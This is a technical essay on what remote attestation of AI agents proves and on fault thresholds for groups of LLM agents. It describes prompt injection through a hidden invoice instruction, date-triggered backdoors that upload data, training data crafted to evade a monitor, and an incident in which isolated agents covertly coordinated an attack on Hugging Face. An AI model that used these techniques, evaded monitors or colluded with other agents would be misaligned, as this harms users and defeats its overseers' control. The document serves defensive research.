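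## What attesting an AI agent's code and weights establishes

Remote attestation can describe programs much larger than a counter. Some cloud services now use it to show which software runs on the servers that host their language models. The attestation report can also identify the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. With further additions, it can describe an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as web search or a shell. If an attested agent were a trusted component, it might fill the role of counters and logs in 2f+1 protocols. But a trusted component has to follow its specification even on a Byzantine host, and a report of what a machine has loaded is only part of the evidence that the component will do so.

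### From a file of weights to a signed report

Hashing a file of weights produces a short value, often 32 bytes, that changes if any weight changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how a processor uses hashes as evidence. When a TEE starts, the processor computes a measurement, a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration. It then uses its attestation key to sign the measurement and a nonce from the verifier. The verifier checks the nonce, the certificates that link the key to the manufacturer, and whether the measurement matches an approved build.

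Weights are often too large to load with the initial code. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud that loads the weights after the TEE has started. The code inside the TEE hashes them, and the signed report includes that hash as extra data. A verifier can therefore trust the hash only as far as it trusts that code, which it identifies from the measurement.

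Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which also need protection. A TEE can extend to NVIDIA's H100 GPU, but Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this did not yet work across several GPUs. In Google's Private AI Compute, a service that processes personal data in the cloud, a front-end server runs in an AMD enclave and opens encrypted channels to servers with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The TPU servers can join only after passing attestation, so a user who has checked the front end relies on it to check the TPU servers. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, which also depends on AMD processors in the host machine.

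### Apple's log of approved builds

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes PCC, the service that handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. Its attestation works as follows:

1. Apple adds the measurements of all PCC code to an append-only public log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days, so that outside researchers can inspect it.
2. A user's device asks a load balancer for available servers. The load balancer does not learn who the user is, so it cannot steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.
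3. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
5. The server answers the request and deletes the user's data.

A PCC server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. The model files have the same integrity protection as the code. An operator therefore cannot pass attestation with an approved build and then load different code or model files.

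In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip among the hardware. Attestation of any component that an attacker could use to steal user data must use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware.

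Apple's requirements for PCC all concern what happens to users' data and how outsiders can verify this, not whether the model gives correct answers.

### Attesting a test result

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a model provider and an auditor who do not trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the provider cannot train on them.

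The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. The provider and the auditor then check the attestation of a newly started TEE, and each sends the TEE encrypted files that only it can open. The TEE runs the tests, signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When users later connect to the deployed model, another TEE confirms that the model's weights match the hash in the log. It also attaches to each answer a signed record of the model, prompt, answer and test result.

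The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 for the same model on an ordinary GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave slightly more than doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

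They also had to compress the weights to fit them into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, and the full model 58.9%. They attribute the gap to the compression and a difference in context size. The two versions have different hashes. A provider can have a TEE attest that the compressed model was produced from the full one, but users of the full model must then accept the compressed model's result as an approximation of the full model's.

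### What the hash of the weights leaves out

The weights determine how a model turns input into probabilities for the next token. An agent's behaviour also depends on the input the model receives and on the programs that act on its output. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes attesting an entire virtual machine, including the agent's runtime software and weights. It also cites a proposed platform that places several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their hashes into a single attested identity.

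*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that checks an agent before running it for each request. The model, the code each tool points to, and the hash of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) must all match the approved versions, or the system refuses to run the agent. The simulation makes these comparisons within one program and uses no signed reports from hardware. If the request later reaches other agents, in another office or organisation, the system does not repeat the checks on them.

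| Part of the agent | How to include it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash it before the model runs | Later messages can contradict it |
| Tools | Hash the code of each tool | A tool may call an outside service that has changed |
| Retrieved text | Record a hash of each document | The document may be false or contain hostile instructions |
| Memory | Hash it after every change | The host may restore an older version |
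| Updates | Publish the new build's measurement | Earlier test results apply to the old build |

PCC avoids the memory problem by keeping no data after a request. Agents that work for a user over weeks need persistent memory, which *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, September 2026) announced for Google's service. Any agent with saved memory needs the same protection against rollback that a counter does. Otherwise, its host could erase its record of a promise by restoring an older copy of the memory.

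### Four premises

The argument that an attested agent is a trusted component needs four premises:

1. The attestation is genuine.
2. The weights it reports are the ones running.
3. There is a specification, and somebody has checked the weights against it.
4. The weights meet the specification on every input.

Whether an attestation is genuine depends partly on who has physical access to the machine, because attackers have extracted attestation keys from current hardware with cheap equipment. It also depends on the manufacturer. When Apple announced PCC, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees if Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple now requires two independent vendors for some components in Google's data centres, so one dishonest or compromised vendor can no longer defeat the attestation of those components. Apple still decides which software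 its devices accept.

**The reported weights are running.** This premise holds if the attested code hashes the weights correctly and prevents anyone from replacing them afterwards. But the code may have bugs. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* described a path traversal flaw in PCC, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program should use. Apple's bounty for it was $150,000. Publishing the software lets researchers look for such flaws, but a server running a flawed build attests correctly until someone finds the flaw.

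With careful engineering and physical security, both premises can be about as strong for an agent as for a counter in the same kind of TEE, although the agent's trusted code is far larger. But an agent's specification differs in kind from a counter's.

A counter such as USIG has a precise specification of three short properties, but nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose agent. "Answer helpfully and do no harm" is too vague to check, and precise rules such as "never send files to an unknown address" cover only a small part of the agent's behaviour.

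A hash of an agent's code does not specify what the code should do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with proprietary code can prove that some program ran correctly, but not that the program has any property the verifier cares about. An auditor can inspect the code and bind the findings to its hash, which lets others rely on the audit without seeing the code. For a language model, though, the findings are usually test scores. The compressed model in *Attestable Audits* produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases on one safety test, so an attestation of that result proves that the model sometimes fails.

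Attesting a model does not even prevent equivocation. A host can run the same attested agent twice, with different prompts or different random choices, and obtain genuine signed records of two conflicting answers. Schnabl and colleagues start each session with empty memory, which protects users' privacy but leaves the agent with no record of what it told anyone else. Preventing the conflict would require a counter or log that limits the agent to one valid statement per slot.

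A designer can prove that a counter meets its specification without trying every message, because the message doesn't affect how the number changes. But in a language model, the input determines the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens, and no known method can prove that the model follows a broad rule of conduct for all of them.

Tests cover a tiny sample of possible inputs. If a model passes all 500 test prompts, the number Schnabl and colleagues used for each benchmark, and real requests resemble those prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.6% of requests. That still allows up to about 6,000 failures per million. The bound doesn't apply when an attacker knows an input that causes a failure and sends it on purpose.

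### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) considers an attacker who trains an agent and publishes its weights. The training data consists of about 9,000 software-engineering conversations, each in two versions. In one, the system date is before 2026 and the agent issues only the commands the task requires. In the other, the date is in 2026 and the agent also issues a command that uploads data to an outside server.

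An agent that learned this pattern would behave well in every test with a 2025 date and begin uploading data in January 2026. Its weights would not change, so its hash and attestation would remain valid. If an organisation chose the agent for its benchmark scores, even careful attestation would only confirm that it was running the attacker's model.

Safety training does not reliably remove such behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's researchers trained models in 2024 to be secretly malicious, and the deception remained after they tried to train it away. The same group found that a simple probe of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. In January 2026 it reported that audits before deployment could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. These results show that audits can find some hidden behaviours, especially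 the more obvious ones, but to support a premise about every input, they would have to find all such behaviours.

Switching off a backdoor is also difficult. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran. A general adjustment based on Anthropic's probe worked no better than random ones. An adjustment built from the trigger worked better, but somebody who downloads a model would not know the trigger.

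### Training data that passes screening

A cautious verifier might demand attested records of how the developer trained the model and screened the training data. These records would rule out some kinds of tampering, but recent experiments show that harmless-looking data can still produce a model that misbehaves.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since Claude could practise against the exact monitor it had to evade. Screening training data is also only one of Anthropic's defences.

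*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found a similar gap with data about false facts. The experiments used two versions of the data for each of seven facts, and only one version made the model misaligned. Two automated screens could not distinguish the two versions. They flagged 2.25% and 1.25% of the examples in the most suspicious-looking set, and none in most sets. By contrast, they flagged 75.8% and 95.5% of a set of openly harmful medical advice.

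Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that the effect of training examples can depend on what else is in the training set. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The sequences contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on them, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't.

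Clarke and colleagues suggest that the extra examples provide contrast. If every example involves both number sequences and Michael, training tends to link the German-speaking trait to the task. Once the data also contains number sequences without Michael or the trait, only the name can explain the difference, so it becomes the trigger. Training for longer on the original 5,000 sequences did not have this effect.

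They found the same pattern with a harmful trait. In their poisoned examples, a model was instructed only to get past the grading program, and it cheated on the tasks. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of prompts that included the instruction, about the same rate as an untrained model. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate did not change under an ordinary system prompt, so a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem.

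These experiments used small models, and a rise to 15.7% is moderate, but they are enough to undermine a certificate that covers each dataset separately. An auditor could train a model on each of two datasets and correctly find both datasets harmless, and a developer could then create a backdoor by combining them.

### Hostile instructions in the input

An agent can also misbehave without any fault in its training. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. An attacker adds an instruction to one invoice, in white text on a white background, to send all payments to a new account. The model receives its operator's instructions and the text of the invoice as one sequence of tokens, and may follow the attacker's instruction as if it came from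 the operator.

If it does, every attestation still succeeds, because the weights, the tools and the system prompt are the approved ones. *AI Identity* (2026) states that a TEE will faithfully execute whatever code it receives, and that neither attestation nor an audit log can establish that an agent's intent was legitimate. The attacker does not need access to the host. In the hybrid fault model, by contrast, someone who can send messages to a trusted counter gains nothing from the content of those messages.

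*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from the job it has permission to do. Its system, AEGIS, is meant for agents on shared supercomputers, and also looks for suspicious combinations of actions by different agents. For the invoice agent, a constraint might allow payments only to accounts already on file. A small program can check that rule without understanding the invoice, so the program is much more like a trusted counter than the model is. However, it would not detect a payment of the wrong amount to the right account.

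### What attestation does achieve

Attestation does prevent silent substitution. Providers can save money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model than they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs that did not match the original weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) adds that a company that fine-tunes models for customers might skip some of their data. A customer who sees only text has little chance of noticing either. If the attestation is genuine, a provider cannot replace the model without changing the hash.

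Attestation also makes other safety work more useful. An audit that can catch an overt saboteur doesn't protect users if the provider later deploys a different model. Attestation lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed. If researchers later discover a backdoor in a model, clients can use its hash to identify every service that runs it and refuse to connect.

Attestation most benefits parties with conflicting interests. Two companies might want one agent to settle a billing dispute, but neither would accept an agent the other could secretly alter. They can agree on the weights, system prompt and tools, run their own tests, and then confirm that this exact agent handled the case. Similarly, if a funding agency uses a model to help assess grant applications, applicants can check that the approved software assessed every proposal, even if the agency keeps the model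 secret to stop people from tailoring proposals to it.

Attestation can remove a dishonest host's power to swap or modify the agent, which is a substantial part of what a Byzantine host could otherwise do. The remaining faults come from the weights and the inputs. Identical agents share the same weights, so when several of them vote, a fault in the weights can affect all their votes.

### Proofs and statistical checks

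A verifier who does not trust the hardware can ask for a cryptographic proof instead. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights (a short value similar to a hash) and proves that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. The security depends on mathematics, so stealing a key from a processor does not help an attacker.

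The main obstacle is the time the provider needs to construct a proof. In November 2026, *Sable* reported that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers. A proof for about 4,000 tokens took 92.5 seconds. At that ratio, an answer that takes ten seconds to compute would take another seven to eight minutes to prove. That delay may be acceptable for settling a dispute afterwards, but a replication protocol would have to wait for the proof before acting on each vote.

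*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method that checks less. The provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to all the intermediate values of a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The verifier recomputes only that path, so a single check can miss a deviation elsewhere in the network. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof with an earlier system called zkLLM. Checking took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals the weights along the path.

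Other methods compare outputs and need no proof from the provider. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier repeats the inference with the same random choices. The results should match except for small numerical differences between machines, so a larger discrepancy suggests that the provider used a different model or setting. The verifier needs a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them. DiFR's tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a large model by using a faster method to draft its tokens.

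*One Token Is Enough* examines an approach that needs even fewer resources. The verifier asks many trivial questions that call for a one-token answer, then compares the frequency of each answer with the known pattern for the model. This requires only ordinary access to the service.

| Method | What it can establish | Reported or expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Approved code ran these weights, if the hardware is sound | 2.2 times the price of the same processor without an enclave; perhaps 5 times overall with protected GPUs |
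| Full cryptographic proof | These weights produced this output | 41 to 50 times the inference time |
| Proof of selected values | The values along a path are consistent with the committed weights | Milliseconds to create and check, about 3.4 megabytes |
| Replay with shared randomness | The output matches the verifier's own run | The verifier repeats the inference |
| One-token fingerprint | Answers to test questions fit the expected model | Many very short queries |

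These figures come from different models and machines, so they indicate only rough orders of magnitude. The fingerprint is also the easiest check to defeat. A provider that recognised the test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A backdoored copy that behaves normally without its trigger might also pass. A full proof would expose both substitutions, because neither the cheaper model nor the backdoored copy has the committed weights. But if the backdoor was already in those weights when the provider committed to them, the proof would be valid for every harmful action the agent took.

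## Fault thresholds for groups of attested AI agents

Attestation can show which weights an agent runs but not that it will behave well, so an attested agent cannot serve as a trusted module. A designer can instead treat every agent as possibly Byzantine and give each one a small trusted counter. A group of 2f+1 agents can then agree on an order of actions even if f of them are faulty. But the assumption that at most f agents will be faulty is hard to justify, because copies of one model tend to fail together.

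### A counter beside each agent

Suppose a module like USIG, the counter in MinBFT, numbers and signs every message an agent sends, and the other agents process each sender's messages in numerical order without gaps. If a purchasing agent tells the finance agent in message 8 that order 12 is approved, then tells the warehouse agent in message 9 that the order is cancelled, the warehouse agent waits to process message 9 until somebody forwards message 8. One agent may be behind another, but both process the sender's messages in the same order.

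The module does not check whether a statement is true or well meant. If a prompt injection leads the agent to approve a fraudulent order, the module signs the approval and every peer receives it. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both honest errors and sabotage as Byzantine behaviour, because the other agents cannot tell them apart.

Ordinary signatures offer less protection than trusted hardware. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes agents that use signed messages to pass parts of a task to one another. An auditor who obtains two conflicting messages for the same step can prove who signed them, but the protocol does not prevent such conflicts.

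The module must also be the agent's only way to communicate. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a related system from the author's company, Enclawed, for agents that run jobs on supercomputers. A hardware device on each machine signs numbered status messages, and a group of coordinators lets a job continue only while the messages keep arriving. The coordinators, not the device, reject reused numbers.

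Metere considered using trusted hardware to run 2f+1 coordinators but kept 3f+1, because a single rolled-back device could break safety. Two quorums of f+1 might also share only one member, so a split would expose at most one culprit. The coordinators handle only a few hundred small transactions, so extra ones add little overhead. Using fewer replicas matters more when each one has to run a large model.

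### Nine agents on three models

Suppose nine agents must agree on the order of changes to a shared database. Three run model P, three run Q and three run R. P has a hidden flaw, and an attacker triggers it in all three copies, so three agents are Byzantine.

Without trusted modules, nine replicas can tolerate only two faults, since tolerating three requires ten. If three of the nine agents are faulty, the six sound agents must be able to decide alone, so a quorum can have at most six members. The three faulty agents, P, can then vote for change x with the three Q agents and for change y with the three R agents. Both changes get six votes, so some sound agents can accept x while others accept y.

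With trusted modules, nine agents can tolerate four faults and use quorums of five. Any two quorums share at least one agent, and no agent can cast two valid votes for the same slot, so x and y cannot both get a quorum. The six sound agents can also form a quorum without P.

If Q has the same flaw, six agents are faulty and neither design works. The three sound agents cannot form a quorum. With modules, the faulty agents still cannot vote twice, but they can give a client five matching false replies, enough for the client to accept them.

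An operator who divides agents equally among models needs at least four models to survive a flaw in one of them, or three if every agent has a working trusted module. To tolerate some broken modules, an operator with nine agents could plan for three faults instead of four and use quorums of six. By the 2f+b+1 formula, the group would then survive if the modules on two of the three faulty agents were broken, but not if a hardware flaw broke the modules on all three.

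### Agreeing on an order and voting on an answer

In the database example, either change could validly go first, and the agents only had to choose the same one. But when agents vote on whether an action is right, they can all follow the protocol and still be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AI validators that violate a security rule by approving write access for an account that should not have it, even though each signs only one vote and none equivocates.

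He and Yu consider N agents, of which f may be Byzantine, and require q endorsements before an action goes ahead. Let e be the largest number of other agents that might endorse the same bad action, and u the largest number that might fail to endorse a good one. They derive three conditions:

- q > f + e, so that a bad action cannot pass.
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting actions cannot both pass.
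- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a good action can pass.

The values of e and u are statistical estimates from tests on a particular kind of task, so the guarantees that depend on them hold only with a stated probability.

Adding a counter module to each agent relaxes only the condition about conflicting actions, to 2q − N > 0, because a Byzantine agent can then cast only one valid vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of the nine agents, and a flaw in one model can make three others endorse a bad action or reject a good one, so f = 1, e = 3 and u = 3. Preventing conflicts without modules takes at least six endorsements, but a good action may get only five. The modules allow q = 5, which satisfies all three conditions. If a second model has the same flaw, no value of q satisfies all three.

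Adding copies of a model does not remove its errors. He and Yu prove that if the copies of one model can reach q by themselves, the risk of approving a bad action is at least the probability that all the copies err together. For example, if a contract's wording misleads every copy, a vote among 90 copies is no better than a vote among nine.

He and Yu also prove that counting votes cannot guarantee a right answer without other evidence, such as a reliable check or a tested limit on shared errors. When an agent tries to launch a job in Metere's system, a fixed program checks the job against the site's policy. In a test with 16 agents, the program blocked all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. But it does not check a job's input data, so an approved job can still produce a wrong result.

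Research on groups of agents often concerns whether they reach correct answers rather than whether they agree on the order of requests. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) notes that methods for combining agents' answers usually assume a trusted coordinator or well-behaved participants, so they are not consensus protocols in the fault-tolerance sense. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems with up to six malicious nodes, or 85.7% of the group. This is consistent with the one-third limit because a non-faulty agent can check the arithmetic and reject six wrong answers, but it cannot work out which of two valid requests the group has put first.

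### How often different models make the same mistake

Running different models should reduce e, but measurements show their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when from different companies, so choosing the best model from each company may not produce a diverse group.

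When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

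*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain expected from independent failures. By contrast, the reliability calculation in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that runs of a model with different random seeds fail independently.

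For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between members. At 0.77, nine forecasters are worth about 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, they are worth about 3.5.

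Mixing models helps in some cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test in which voting among three programs reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a vote across different models corrected 36 of 37 failures by individual models. But that test covered only seven substances. One model failed on one substance and another failed on three, so there was a 4/7 chance that their failures would not overlap even if they were unrelated.

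An operator also needs a way to tell which models are likely to fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored how often two models shared a wrong answer, with zero meaning no more often than chance. Pairs whose answers to open questions differed most in meaning scored 0.139, almost the same as the most similar pairs, at 0.141. A measure based on patterns that compression software finds in the models' text was more useful, with the score falling from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which was still above chance.

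Attestation can worsen the problem of shared faults if the group admits only one approved set of weights, because every agent then has the same flaws. A better policy would use attestation to limit how many agents run each model, for example to four out of nine. But models with different hashes can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

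### The July 2026 incident

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in the main phase joined.

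A group of 1,200 replicas can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine members without trusted modules and 599 with them, so 700 would exceed both limits. These agents were not running an agreement protocol, though, and they were not a random sample, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and only these 1,200 found the board. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, which gave them a common reason to cheat.

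The incident shows that a fault can spread through messages among agents with similar dispositions. Because the agents recruited one another, it does not measure how often separate copies fail independently. Counters would not have stopped the spread, because the agents could recruit others without contradicting themselves. Attesting the agents' weights would not have stopped it either.

### Identical weights, different outputs

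State machine replication requires deterministic commands, but *LogAct* (2026) points out that agents are non-deterministic and act on an outside environment. Two copies of one model can give different answers to the same prompt even when both always choose the most likely next token.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A tiny difference may change one token, and every later token depends on that token.

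According to a forum summary, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running one prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. Keeping the order of addition the same for all batch sizes made every run produce the same answer.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fix can reduce throughput by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a reproducible answer cut the throughput of a batch of 11 requests by 56%. CoRun instead processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in batches padded to a fixed size. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the earlier fix and 32.6 with CoRun. Overall, throughput was 15% to 324% higher with CoRun than with the earlier fix.

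The guarantees of CoRun and *BlockLock* (November 2026), a similar method, do not extend across different hardware or software versions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that separate graphics cards of the same model produced identical results, provided that the software, number format and division of work between cards also matched.

Work on reproducing results across different hardware is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) achieved identical results for one type of model layer on three generations of NVIDIA hardware. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) used only whole numbers to avoid rounding differences and obtained identical outputs from a language model on ARM and x86 processors.

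An operator has to choose which faults a comparison of results should catch. If the agents run identical models on identical machines, their results can be compared exactly, which can reveal a tampered machine but not an error in the model. Using different models may reveal such an error, but their answers will rarely have the same wording, so the group needs a fixed rule for deciding which answers are equivalent.

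Replicas can avoid the comparison by treating a model's output as an input to the service. One agent runs the model, and the replicas agree on its proposed action before anyone carries it out, as PBFT's replicas agree on a timestamp chosen by the leader. LogAct similarly records an agent's actions in a shared log before execution. In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026), the replicas agree on a log of evidence, and each replica's model reasons about it separately. Either way, an ordinary protocol can keep the log consistent, but the replicas still need a way to reject a bad action.

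### Experiments with agents that must agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement themselves instead of relying on a conventional protocol. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents had settled on the same number, which one of them had started with.

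No agent could send different messages to different peers, which is roughly the guarantee that counters and message forwarding would provide. Even so, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded when every agent was honest. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and the overall rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that some peers might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

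Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the success rate, mostly because the group ran out of time rather than because it accepted a bad number. Preventing equivocation protects safety, but it did not ensure liveness in these groups.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a similar game with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B. With two Byzantine agents, well within the one-third limit, the honest agents agreed in only one of ten runs at the standard setting. They then added a simple filter that removed the lowest and highest proposals before each agent saw them, as many from each end as there were Byzantine agents. All ten runs then succeeded.

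The filter suited this attack because the Byzantine agents pushed towards the ends of the range. An attacker who proposed moderate numbers might evade it. Both studies also used small models, so their success rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The studies do support letting conventional software run the agreement protocol and using the language model only to propose or assess actions.

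Tests of answer quality also tend to use simple attacks. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), up to nine agents wrote answers and others scored them. The faulty writers inserted advertisements or changed numbers, and the faulty scorers gave those answers 100 and honest answers zero. A capable attacker could write a plausible wrong answer instead.

### Who owns the machines

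If the agents in a group work for different companies, their counters must resist malicious owners as well as outside attackers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes a similar point about audit logs. An append-only log that the operator runs may reveal tampering, but its users still have to trust the operator.

An owner can also exploit non-determinism without breaking the counter, by running its agent 50 times and having only the answer it likes best certified. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on the random seed and exact input beforehand and using reproducible inference, so that others can repeat the run.

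Agents that share an owner can fail together, as can agents that share a model. Suppose three companies each run one agent on each of models P, Q and R. With trusted modules, the nine agents can tolerate four faults. This is enough for either a dishonest company or a flawed model, since each affects three agents, but not for both, which together affect five because one agent belongs to both groups. With four companies and four models, the 16 agents can tolerate seven faults, the number that one dishonest company and one flawed model can cause together. Without modules, tolerating both would take six companies and six models, or 36 agents.

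An agent that argues for its owner's interests is not necessarily faulty. If two sellers' agents and one buyer's agent vote on a price, the sellers' agents can outvote the buyer's without breaking any rule. The three can still use a 2f+1 protocol to agree on the order of offers and acceptances, but a sale should require the buyer's signed consent, not a majority vote.
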